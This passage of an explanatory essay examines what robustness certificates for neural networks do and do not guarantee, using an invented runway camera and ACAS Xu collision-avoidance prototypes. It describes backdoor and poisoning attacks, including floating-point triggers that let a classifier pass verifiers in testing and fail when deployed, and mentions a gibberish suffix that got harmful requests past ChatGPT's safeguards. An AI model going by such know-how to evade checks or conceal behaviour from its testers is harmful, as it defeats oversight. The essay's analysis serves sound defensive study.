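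These attacks don't contradict a theorem in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, which states that if a model certifies its answer to an input, the input "is not an adversarial example". The proof assumes that the attacker moved the image by no more than the certified distance. The original must then lie inside the certified neighbourhood and have the same label, so the attack hasn't changed the model's answer. Ghiasi and Vo and their colleagues moved the image further than the certified distance. Theorem 1 of the 2025 paper makes no assumption about how far the attacker moved the image, so the two theorems are compatible. Which one applies in the invented tower depends on what an attacker could do to the video feed. The certificate can't show this, because the system never sees the original frame, so it can't measure how far the received one has moved.

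### How certificates can help attackers

A certificate can also help an attacker. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Et Tu Certifications* that an attacker doesn't need to search within the certified radius. They built an attack that uses certificates to find adversarial examples faster and with smaller changes to the image, and tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For smoothed models, they assumed that the attacker knows the noise level and can calculate how the output responds to changes in the image, though they report that a rough estimate of the noise also works. They looked for adversarial examples that would themselves be certified, because an image on the decision boundary would have a certified radius of zero and would probably attract attention.

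Their main result is that the attack produced the smallest perturbations 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size by more than 10%. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the comparison with the strongest rival, a standard attack called PGD, is fair because both attacks succeeded on just over 90% of images. The gain there was moderate, with a median size of 0.83 against 0.92 for PGD. On ImageNet at the same noise level, the gap was much wider, at 1.14 against 2.05, but the new attack succeeded on only 63% of images and PGD on 82%. Because the medians include only successful attacks, some of that gap may come from the new attack failing on the harder images. The new attack was clearly faster, at 4.5 seconds per image against 51.

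The new attack does not invalidate the certificates. Its perturbations have to be larger than the certified radius, and on CIFAR-10 they were typically 56% larger. The finding concerns the risk of publishing the radius. Cullen, Liu and colleagues advise suppliers to keep certificates highly confidential, along with the vote shares, because anyone who knows σ can use those shares to calculate the radius. They acknowledge that a determined attacker could instead build a substitute model with more effort.

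This advice is awkward for a supplier who hopes to earn trust by showing how strong each guarantee is. In the invented tower, an outsider would learn nothing from a radius on the controller's screen, but might learn something from one in a data feed that other companies can read. Secrecy would make little difference against an attacker who has a copy of the model and can calculate the certificates.

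### The charge of "security theater"

Security theatre usually means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues apply the phrase to today's certificates, implying that they add little protection and that people feel safer because of them. Their paper considers the replies that partial protection is still protection and that researchers write about certification for technical users who understand its limits.

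The reply about partial protection has good support. A guaranteed minimum accuracy is worth having even if it holds only for small perturbations, because tests against known attacks guarantee no minimum. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* also cites work on vision systems in which models trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on the inputs where they were robust. If that holds for a given product, a certificate is some evidence that the answer is right. But the link is statistical, and an attacker can reverse it, as the CIFAR-10 forgeries with their larger radii show. Some certified defences are also harder to attack than others. Vo and colleagues judged the one that cleans images with a diffusion model to be the most effective of the three they attacked. At σ = 0.25, their success rate against it ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on how much they could change the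 picture.

So "theater" seems too strong for the mathematics. But the worry about false assurance remains, because partial protection helps only if people keep their other protections. If the deployer of the invented system does without a second camera because of the certificate, or its controllers stop checking the label against the video, the tower could be less safe than one with no certificate, even if every certificate is valid.

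The reply about technical users is weaker. Readers who follow the formula for the radius can see that it doesn't include the correct label, but specialists still make mistakes with these numbers. Sun and colleagues surveyed thirteen smoothing papers from leading conferences. Ten adapted the underlying model and claimed the best results to date, and seven of those ten based the claim on the average certified radius without showing better certified accuracy at every radius. These researchers surely knew that a certificate doesn't make an answer right, so the survey isn't evidence that they misread individual certificates. It does suggest that expertise is a poor safeguard against summary figures that make results look better than they are. Certificates also can't protect anyone else if only specialists use them, and the field's defenders want certified models in real systems, where most of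 the people relying on them will not have read the proofs.

In 2023 those same defenders conceded that practitioners had not widely adopted certified defences, which limits how many people certificates could have misled by then. The dispute has produced no evidence on whether users do over-read them. Cullen, Montague and colleagues base their argument on what users are likely to expect of the word "guaranteed". They call for research on those expectations but did not measure any themselves. Cullen, Liu and colleagues warn of a "false sense of security" among non-experts but did not ask any. To test the claim, researchers would have to show people a certified label, ask them what it guarantees, and see whether they trust it when it is wrong.

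## Disturbances and attacks that the guarantee does not cover

A certificate that covers small input changes in one norm may give little protection against an attacker whose changes are small in another. Many ordinary disturbances, such as a slight camera movement, are large in every norm that certificates commonly use.

### Converting a radius from one norm to another

Theorem 2 in the 2025 position paper by Cullen, Montague and colleagues gives the exchange rate between norms. Suppose an input has d values and a certificate with radius r in the ℓp norm, but the attacker keeps the perturbation small in the ℓq norm instead. The certificate leaves room for adversarial examples at any ℓq size above

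min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r

A guarantee against changes of size up to r in the ℓp norm also covers changes measured in the ℓq norm, if they are below a certain limit. If q is smaller than p, the limit is r. If q is larger than p, the limit is less than r, and it shrinks as the number of input values grows.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet models, has 150,528 values. Suppose it has the same ℓ2 radius as the invented runway frame, 0.64, and the attack is limited by the largest change it makes to any one value. Then p is 2, q is infinite and the multiplier is 1/√150,528, or about 1/388. The guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is therefore about 0.00165, or 0.42 of a step on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

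Values in stored images change in whole steps, so this certificate doesn't cover an invisible change of one step to every value. It covers one-step changes to up to about 26,600 values, or 18% of the image. For the invented million-pixel black-and-white frame, the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is only 0.16 of a step.

An ℓ∞ certificate also gives only a weak ℓ2 guarantee. If it covers changes of up to 2/255, it guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255, or about 0.008, because an attacker can concentrate the entire ℓ2 change in one pixel.

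A supplier can't easily avoid this problem by smoothing with a different kind of noise. Mohapatra and colleagues cite results showing that, for norms with a large p, methods based only on vote shares cannot both certify large radii and keep high accuracy. For ℓ∞, the achievable radius shrinks with the square root of d, just as it does in the conversion. They prove that these limits don't apply to methods that also measure how the vote shares change around the image. In practice they used only the first derivative, which improved the ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10 but didn't remove the problem.

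### Movement of the camera

Suppose the left half of a 224 by 224 colour image is white and the right half is black, and the picture shifts one pixel to the left. One column of 224 pixels changes from white to black, and with three colours per pixel, 672 values change by the full range. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of 672, or about 26, which is 40 times the radius of 0.64. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible. Most real edges are softer, but if the two halves differed by only 0.1 in brightness, the ℓ2 distance would still be 2.6. Wind shaking the mast of the invented tower's camera could easily shift the picture by a pixel.

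Using a larger radius would not be a sensible fix, because a certificate that covered the shift of 26 would also cover the change from goldfinch to pineapple, a distance of 19 according to Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues.

Researchers have instead built certificates that measure a movement by its own parameter, such as an angle. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, presents Super-DeepG, a tool that handles rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. It is intended for verifying networks that detect runways during landing. For a rotation of up to a few degrees, the tool calculates each pixel's value at a sample of angles and fits one straight line below those values and another above them. It then moves the lines apart, using a limit on how fast the pixel can change with the angle, until they bound the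 pixel's value at every angle in between. A verifier checks the network on every image whose pixel values lie between their lines. Some of those images could not result from any rotation, so the proof can fail even for a robust network. Super-DeepG is up to 526 times faster than the method it builds on.

Smoothing can also use random rotations or other transformations instead of pixel noise. *TSS* (2020) reports 63.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for rotations within 30 degrees, and 30.4% on ImageNet for rotation. It also certifies against blur, changes in brightness, and rotation combined with a change in brightness. These certificates cover changes that are very large in ℓ2 distance, but only the specified types of change. A certificate for rotation doesn't cover a rotated image with a few altered pixels unless the researchers included both in the threat model.

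Turning a flat picture is also different from moving a camera. When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift across the picture more than distant ones, and some objects come out from behind others. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) notes that norm-bounded attacks can't directly model a change of viewpoint. It describes earlier certificates for camera motion that need a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the scene. For the invented tower, a survey of the empty runway would probably not be enough, because the map would also need to include any aircraft or vehicle there at the time.

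### Light and weather

Airbus has worked on a real counterpart to the invented runway camera. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, verified a prototype network that labels images of the runway taken from a taxiing aircraft as "Aircraft", "Vehicle", "Person" or "Negative", for no object. The images are black and white, 32 by 32 pixels, and were cut out of larger frames and shrunk. The network labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%) correctly, and the researchers verified its robustness only on those. They note that Airbus will not use this network in its products.

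The network was checked against noise, brightness and contrast. Noise is any change to the pixels up to a given ℓ∞ size. A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, and a contrast change stretches or squeezes all the values around a fixed average. The brightness check added one input to the network, which feeds the same number into every pixel, and the verifier considered every value of that number within a range. This lets the verifier cover large changes with little computation. Brightening a 32 by 32 image by 0.1 is an ℓ2 change of 3.2, but the verifier only has to check the images along one line, from darkest to brightest, instead of a whole ball.

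The network was much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. Elboher and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, since outdoor light is hard to predict and engineers can reduce some camera noise. The comparison is a little uneven, however, because the proof considers the worst noise pattern an attacker could choose, whereas noise from a camera sensor is mostly random and would seldom form that pattern. A failed proof for noise is therefore weak evidence that the network would fail on an ordinary grainy picture.

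The brightness result is also narrower than the word "brightness" suggests, because it covers only changes that affect the whole picture equally. It excludes a cloud's shadow across half the runway and glare that bleaches one part of the picture. Fog is closer to a loss of contrast, but it obscures distant objects more than near ones and may come with noise, and the method used by Elboher and colleagues has no immediate way to combine noise with contrast. They could verify noise and brightness together, but for 48 of the images the analysis did not finish within the limit of 80 hours per image. They describe the number of operating conditions, including weather, time of day and scenery, as "effectively infinite".

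Proofs for detectors, which must locate an object as well as name it, can be narrower still. *VerifIoU* (2024) studies a network that draws a box around the runway during an approach to land. If the paper's pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the brightness change it considers is about half a step on the 0-to-255 scale. For one image, the guaranteed minimum overlap between the box and the runway's true position fell to 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match, though the real overlap may be higher.

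The same work combines this detector with a second network that finds the corners of the runway. The detector tolerated white noise of 0.0002, but the second network tolerated only 0.00000001. The guarantee for the combined system therefore covers only the smaller amount, which is less than the smallest possible change to a stored image. A supplier who quoted the detector's figure for the whole system would overstate the guarantee by a factor of 20,000.

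No certificate can solve the problem of a dirty lens. If mud on the lens completely hides a truck on a runway, the image contains no trace of the truck, and a model might reasonably label the runway "clear". A proof that the label stays the same for every possible smear would then guarantee the same wrong label for all of them. The deployer needs a cleaner lens or a separate check that reports when the view is blocked.

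### Patches, broken cameras and tampered training data

An attacker who can't reach the video feed may still be able to put something in front of the camera. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* lists spectacles and T-shirts that fooled face recognition, and patches that made a vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit. Such a patch changes a few pixels a great deal. If a printed sheet on the invented runway covered 20 by 20 pixels and changed each by 0.5, the ℓ2 distance would be 10, far outside the radius of 0.64. A certificate for patches would have to limit the patch's area but let the pixels inside it take any value. It would not cover a larger patch, or two patches if the proof assumed one.

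The threat model also excludes broken equipment, such as a camera whose video freezes. Dead pixels or a lost colour channel usually change the image by far more than the certified radius. Even if a certificate covered these changes, the controller would still need to detect the camera fault.

Some attacks happen before the model is in use. Someone who can alter the training data could label every picture of a grey vehicle "clear". The model would learn the mistake, and its wrong answers could have large certified radii, since the calculation does not involve the training data. A subtler attacker might plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Suppose the trigger for the invented model is a bright square of 8 by 8 pixels that raises each pixel by 0.8. Adding the square to a frame of an occupied runway changes the frame by 6.4 in ℓ2 distance.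 The square could change the label to "clear" even if the frame had a valid certified radius of 0.64.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues say that most certificates do not cover backdoors or attempts to copy a model by querying it. They add that researchers have begun to build certificates for some other kinds of attack. A deployer who read "certified against backdoors" would need to ask which part of the system the guarantee covered, and how much of the training data an attacker could change before the guarantee no longer held.

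### Edited words

An ℓp radius has no obvious meaning for text, because a sentence has no brightness values that an attacker can raise slightly. Certificates for text therefore tend to cover a limited number of edits. Cullen, Montague and colleagues mention certificates based on edit distance, the number of characters, words or other items one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Such a certificate might guarantee that a filter gives a message the same label after any three edits.

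Edit distance measures meaning about as loosely as ℓ2 distance measures the content of a photograph. Adding "not" to "the runway is clear" is a single edit that reverses the message, so a model with a guarantee for one edit would have to give both messages the same label. Someone could also reword the whole sentence without changing its meaning, which would take far more edits than the guarantee covers. Attacks on chatbots can also take many edits, since adding a string of twenty words would count as twenty insertions. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* describes a string of gibberish that, added to the end of a harmful request, helped to get it past ChatGPT's safeguards.

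The certificates that Cullen, Montague and colleagues mention cover sequence classifiers, which return one label. A chatbot writes free text, so a proof would first have to define which of its many possible answers count as the same. According to *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, standard attention, a basic component of language models, also has no Lipschitz bound. A Lipschitz certificate for a language model would therefore need a modified design.

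### Rounding errors in real computers

Even within the threat model, the proof may not hold for the running program. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that rounding can make the calculated radius slightly too large, and that an attacker can find adversarial examples between the true radius and the calculated one.

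One attack first finds the shortest direction to the decision boundary and moves the image in that direction by almost exactly the certified radius. It then tries thousands of neighbouring points that differ only in the last few digits. For one image of a handwritten digit, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925, but a slightly smaller change, of size 333.6087764918924, altered the label.

The researchers tried this attack on linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. They trained 45 models, each to tell two handwritten digits apart, and broke certificates for at least one image in 44 of them. The highest success rate was 23%. However, they measured the size of each change to an image with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so rounding may have made the changes look smaller than they were. When they used a strict upper limit on the size instead,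 they succeeded against only 11 models, and for at most 0.16% of images. Much of the 23% may therefore come from rounding in the measurement.

For neural networks, Jin and colleagues used only the looser measurement. A verifier called β-CROWN wrongly approved 53 of 2,078 attacks on a very small network. Another method, which uses a general optimisation program, wrongly approved 1,531 of 9,671 attacks (16%) on a normally trained network with 100 hidden units. They also report success rates of up to 21% against randomized smoothing, but that figure deserves little weight because Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, could not reproduce it. Voráček and Hein point out that Jin and colleagues seem to have counted a simple majority of noisy votes as a changed label and to have tried many candidates per image, so some of the successes may be due to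 chance.

Voráček and Hein nevertheless found a more serious weakness in smoothing, which arises because the last digits can reveal the original number when a computer adds noise to it and rounds the result. They wrote a one-line classifier that exploits this, and standard smoothing certified it to a radius of 1.26 although the label changed at a distance of about 0.82. They then built a classifier for two groups of CIFAR-10 images. On 1,000 known test images, it had a certified accuracy of 100% at a radius of 3, but every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest supplier could combine such a classifier with a normal one and pass a test whose images had leaked, much as some car makers cheated on emissions tests by detecting them.

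Models that nobody has rigged seem to fare much better. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested three normally trained networks with a Lipschitz certifier that does its own arithmetic exactly. For every certified test image, a search within the usual radius found no other ordinary stored image that the network would label differently. False certificates appeared only at radii of about two millionths or less. Running the networks with half as many bits per number raised that limit to 0.009, more than two brightness steps in one pixel.

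Murray then added a huge constant inside each network and subtracted it again at the end. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic, adding the constant rounds away digits that matter. The altered digit classifier still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. The search may have missed other false certificates.

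Jin and colleagues propose fixing the problem with rounded interval arithmetic. The program replaces every number with a small range, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and reports the lowest radius in the final range. This cut the success rate of their attacks against randomly generated linear classifiers to zero. They didn't test it on neural networks. They also warn against subtracting a small safety margin from the radius instead, because the error depends on the model and the data. In a contrived example, it reached about 1,000.

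The repair still leaves a gap if the range describes the exact mathematical network and the tower runs a slightly different version. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show how much the difference can matter. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding. The 64-bit format gives 1. The order of additions can change a result in the same way, and that order depends on the processor, the software and even the number of images the computer handles at once.

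Szász and colleagues used sums of this kind as triggers for backdoors in a digit classifier. One version labelled 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. All eight verifiers they tested missed a backdoor of this type. Another version, in one software setup, was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images together and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time. Half the verifiers missed it. If the supplier of the invented camera tested stored frames in batches but processed live frames one at a time, a classifier with a backdoor like this could pass every test and then fail as soon as it was deployed.

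Better methods exist for some cases. Voráček and Hein use integers to draw the noise in whole brightness steps, so that rounding can't leak information. On CIFAR-10 this took 9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82, and the certified accuracy of ordinary models barely changed. Murray's certifier adds an allowance for rounding in the network and rejects every certificate that the searches had disproved. It takes milliseconds per image, though the tests used fairly simple networks. Szász and colleagues offer no general remedy and expect that a sound verifier will have to assume a great deal about the computer, such as a fixed order of operations.

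Rounding is probably a smaller risk than fog for an honestly trained runway model. Rounding matters more when the deployer has reason to distrust the supplier or anyone else who could change the model's weights. Jin and colleagues knew of no certified system in use in 2022, so their attack showed a risk for future products.

### Norm-bounded certificates as a minimum requirement

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* accepts much of this criticism. It says that the usual threat model is both too weak, because real attackers aren't limited to changes within a norm bound, and too strong, because it assumes an attacker with complete control over the input. It still defends ℓp robustness as a minimal requirement for security-critical use. If an invisible change can alter a model's answer, the model evidently relies on features that mean nothing to a person, and there is little reason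 to trust it with larger changes.

The paper also argues that no better general standard than the ℓp ball is available, because nobody can write down a formula for "looks the same to a person". A developer could train a second network to judge whether two images look alike, but an attacker might then fool both networks at once, and the proof would be worthless. An ℓp ball is a crude measure of similarity, but it is exactly defined. Its mathematics also carries over to other changes, as work on geometric certificates shows. A certificate for rotation limits the angle much as an ℓ∞ certificate limits the change to each pixel.

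This is a good answer to the objection that ℓp certificates are pointless because they leave so much out, since a minimum requirement is supposed to leave things out. But today's certificates don't always meet the minimum that the argument describes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues observe that certified regions are often too small to rule out imperceptible attacks. The norm conversion shows, for example, that an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 doesn't cover a change of one brightness step in every pixel of a 224 by 224 photograph. An ℓ∞ certificate for 2/255 does cover that change, so a supplier who claims to meet the minimum has to say which norm and radius it means.

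The requirement is also debatable as a minimum for every system. Someone who can alter individual pixels in the invented tower's video feed can probably replace the whole frame with yesterday's picture of an empty runway, and securing the feed would do more to stop them than any certificate. If nobody can reach the feed, the worst-case pattern of tiny changes is unlikely to appear by accident, and testing the camera in rain and low sun may be more useful to the deployer. The requirement makes most sense where an attacker can make small changes but not large ones, perhaps because a person or another program would notice a large one.

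## Why a verified network does not make a collision avoidance system safe

A proof about a network that labels photographs usually covers only a small neighbourhood of one image, because the network has so many inputs. Some networks designed to steer aircraft have just five, so researchers can prove how they behave across wide ranges of distance and speed. This makes them a good test of how much we can learn about a system from a proof about the network inside it. The most studied are prototypes from the development of ACAS X, a family of airborne collision avoidance systems. Researchers proved that these prototypes had several sensible properties, yet the same networks could still steer an aircraft into the path of another.

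### Lookup tables and the ACAS Xu prototype

Regulators require all large commercial aircraft to carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has led the development of a successor, ACAS X. ACAS Xa, for airliners, also gives vertical advisories, while ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can advise turns. Both are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

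The designers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the possible states of the encounter, the available advisories and the probability of each next state. A computer uses this model to score every advisory in every state, with a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for an alert. The scores form a large lookup table. In flight, the system finds the current state in the table and issues the advisory with the best score.

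The table for ACAS Xu's turn advisories takes up more than 2 GB, even after being reduced by a factor of about 180. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives 512 MB as the memory of a current flight management computer. To save space, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, which together need less than 3 MB. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn of 1.5 degrees per second to the left or right, or a strong turn of 3 degrees per second to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the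 lowest score.

### What Reluplex proved

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a program that can prove statements about such networks. To prove that a network never gives a certain answer within a range of encounters, the program searches that range for an input that produces the answer. The search is hard because each of a network's 300 hidden units either passes on its input or outputs zero, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear constraints, and considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no such input exists and the statement is true. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their results fall short of a full guarantee because they used floating-point arithmetic for speed.

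The tests of Reluplex covered ten properties. Property 3 is that the network never answers "clear of conflict" if an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the equipped aircraft. Property 5 is that the network advises a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex proved property 3 for all 42 networks on which it was tested, and property 5 for the one network it concerns.

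Four other properties also held on every network tested. Property 1 held on 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on property 7. Property 8 was false. The program found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct this by retraining.

Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues judged the failures acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. A solver can find a violation, but someone who understands the system has to decide whether it matters. That is difficult if the description of the property changes from one paper to another. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull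 Generation* (2026) describes property 2 as requiring that "clear of conflict" not be the *best* option, and calls violations "unsafe". Applied to the original range of encounters, this would forbid the network to treat a distant, much slower aircraft as harmless.

The formal version of Property 3 covers only intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with the equipped aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more, although the property sounds as if it covers head-on encounters in general. At those speeds the aircraft would meet in less than a second, and a strong turn would move the equipped aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet. If both are at the same altitude, the property guarantees that the network will advise a turn when it is already too late for one. The property is still worth checking, since a network that output "clear of conflict" there would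 plainly be faulty, but it doesn't establish that the turn comes in time.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, the same kind of guarantee as a certified radius in the ℓ∞ norm. They picked five arbitrary encounters and checked whether small changes to the inputs of one network could alter its advisory. For three encounters, changing each input by up to 0.1 could not alter the advisory. For the other two, the limit was between 0.025 and 0.05.

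It would make no sense to require robustness at every input. Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan (2019) point out in *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* that a chain of small steps connects any two inputs, so a network that was robust at every point would have to give the same answer to all of them. A collision avoidance network has to give different advice for different inputs. Near the boundary between two advisories, some tiny change in the input will switch the advisory, which may be harmless if both would keep the aircraft apart.

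### From single advisories to whole encounters

The Reluplex properties are open-loop: each concerns a single run of a network, from one set of inputs to one advisory. Closed-loop verification also covers what happens after the advisory. The aircraft turns, the distance and angles change, and a second later the system runs again with new inputs. It may also use a different network, because the choice depends on the previous advisory. An encounter can last a minute or more, so a series of advisories that each look reasonable may still lead to a collision.

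An open-loop proof doesn't directly show whether the aircraft will collide. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work and suggested combining their method with research on safe regions. Julian and Kochenderfer, who had both worked on Reluplex, call the Reluplex properties "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019).

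A certificate for the hypothetical runway camera would be open-loop too, because it covers a single frame. Whether a landing aircraft hit a vehicle would also depend on later frames, when the label reached the controller's screen, and what the controller told the pilot.

Open-loop tests of the prototype are still common. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses the same ten properties in 186 checks. It allows 116 seconds for each check, although some originally took days or never finished. The checks are useful for comparing verification programs, but an outsider could easily mistake a program's high score in the ACAS Xu category for a result about aircraft.

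### Collisions under favourable assumptions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the 45 networks prevent collisions over their whole operating range. To make this easier, they assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an equipped aircraft that also keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory immediately and exactly, turning at the advised rate. They acknowledge that a real system would also have to cope with manoeuvring intruders, pilot delay and sensor noise, but reason that it should at least be safe under ideal conditions.

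Bak and Tran round the state of the encounter to a grid before each run of a network, which they call state quantization. Each network then has a limited number of possible inputs, so a computer can try the ones that matter instead of analysing the inside of the network. They then worked backwards from the collisions, dividing all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft had been at the same altitude throughout.

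For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see which of those earlier states would have produced the advisory in question. They discarded the rest and repeated the step, going back another second each time. If no earlier states remained, nothing could lead to that group of collisions. If the remaining states reached a distance of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, they had found a complete path from an ordinary starting position to a near-collision.

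Such a path might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each one with the original networks and exact inputs. If the aircraft stayed apart, they repeated the search with a finer grid. They proved that this process eventually either finds a real failure or shows that the rounded system is safe.

It usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one case, the equipped aircraft was flying at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the slow aircraft couldn't get out of the way and the two came within 309 feet. A longer detection range might solve this, though the networks would probably need retraining.

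In the second, more worrying case, a fast intruder was approaching from behind, and the equipped aircraft was already clear of its path. The starting positions and speeds imply that the two would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if the equipped aircraft had flown straight. Instead, the system advised a long right turn, which brought the aircraft back into the intruder's path, and the distance fell to 254 feet. Bak and Tran note that the usual measure of such systems, which compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system over many simulations, can look good even when the system causes some collisions.

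Bak and Tran found further failures when they restricted the speeds. With the equipped aircraft at 964 feet per second and a gap in altitude that closed over 75 seconds, the final distance was 498.5 feet, just under the limit. In another case, the intruder flew at 390 feet per second (about 270 mph) and the equipped aircraft at 111 feet per second (about 75 mph). The advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, as the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft and the numerical value of its bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider the likely cause to be this jump in the network's input, which occurred although the intruder's direction had hardly changed.

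The favourable assumptions leave out much that can go wrong in flight, which would weaken a proof of safety. But they make the failures more convincing, because a noisy sensor or slow pilot cannot have caused them. The failures are still not predictions of accidents, since a real intruder's pilot might also take action and several of the cases involve an intruder close to the speed of sound. The case with the jump in bearing, however, involves ordinary speeds.

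Random testing would probably have missed many of these cases. Developers had earlier evaluated the system with 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size with aircraft at the same altitude and random starting positions and speeds. They found an average of 17 near-collisions per batch, nearly all with a fast intruder and a slow equipped aircraft. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches had none.

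Bak and Tran did prove that the rounded system never allows a near-collision at the once-a-second checks if the equipped aircraft flies within a narrow speed range, between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof doesn't apply to the original networks without rounding. The study concerns an early prototype, as its title states, and not the fielded system, so it doesn't show that collision avoidance equipment on today's aircraft has these faults.

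### Closed-loop proofs and their conditions

Julian and Kochenderfer had reached a more encouraging result three years earlier, with different networks. They built two simplified systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X, because some ACAS X systems were still in development and not public. VerticalCAS advises an aircraft to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS advises it to turn.

Their method divides the possible encounters into small cells and uses a verification program to find every advisory a network could give in each cell. It then calculates which cells the aircraft could reach one second later under any of those advisories, and repeats this until the set of reachable cells stops changing. If the set never includes a near-collision, the system is safe under the stated conditions. A failed proof doesn't show that the system is unsafe, because the calculation deliberately includes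 some movements that could not happen.

The proof that VerticalCAS prevents near-collisions assumes that the intruder stays level. It still held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but failed at 6. With a pilot delay of up to three seconds, near-collisions became reachable. The network would advise a descent, then switch to advising a climb because the aircraft was still climbing under an older advisory. After Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule against reversing the advice more than once, the calculation showed no near-collisions with this delay.

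HorizontalCAS also passed, with the equipped aircraft fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder flying straight at 185. A slight deviation in the turn rates invalidated the proof, and even retrained networks that raised more alerts tolerated only 0.2 degrees per second. Initial attempts to prove safety failed when both aircraft had the same speed. They also failed when the position measurements could be wrong by up to 5%, because the networks could then switch between strong left and strong right turns until a near-collision became reachable. The results support the method's ability to prove safety despite pilot delay in VerticalCAS but not despite sensor error in HorizontalCAS, although the introduction suggests that it can handle both slow pilots and inaccurate sensors.

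Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, applied a forward method to the ACAS Xu prototype itself. They followed the aircraft's motion continuously instead of checking it once a second. They fixed the speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second, put both aircraft at the same altitude, and assumed the intruder flew straight and the sensors detected it from 8,000 feet away. After 12 days of computing, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the possible starting states. The other 9.7% are unresolved and don't necessarily lead to collisions. The proofs failed most often when the intruder approached from the front left or front right.

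The 90.3% figure can't be compared with the aviation requirement quoted in the paper, which is that the probability of a catastrophic failure must be less than one in a billion per hour of flight. A share of starting states doesn't measure how often aircraft meet in those states, or how often a sensor or computer fails during an encounter.

These findings are consistent with those of Bak and Tran, who proved the rounded version of the prototype safe in about a minute when they fixed the speeds at the 200 and 185 feet per second used for HorizontalCAS. The prototype networks can thus pass at one pair of speeds and fail at another, so "verified collision avoidance" means little unless it comes with the speeds and other conditions.

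### Checking the original table

The networks discussed so far all imitate a table, and the table can also be wrong. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) examined the table for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, as part of its development for the FAA. They used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to work out "safe regions". An advisory's safe region contains every relative position and speed from which following that advisory prevents a near-collision. They then compared these regions with the table's advice at nearly 649 billion points.

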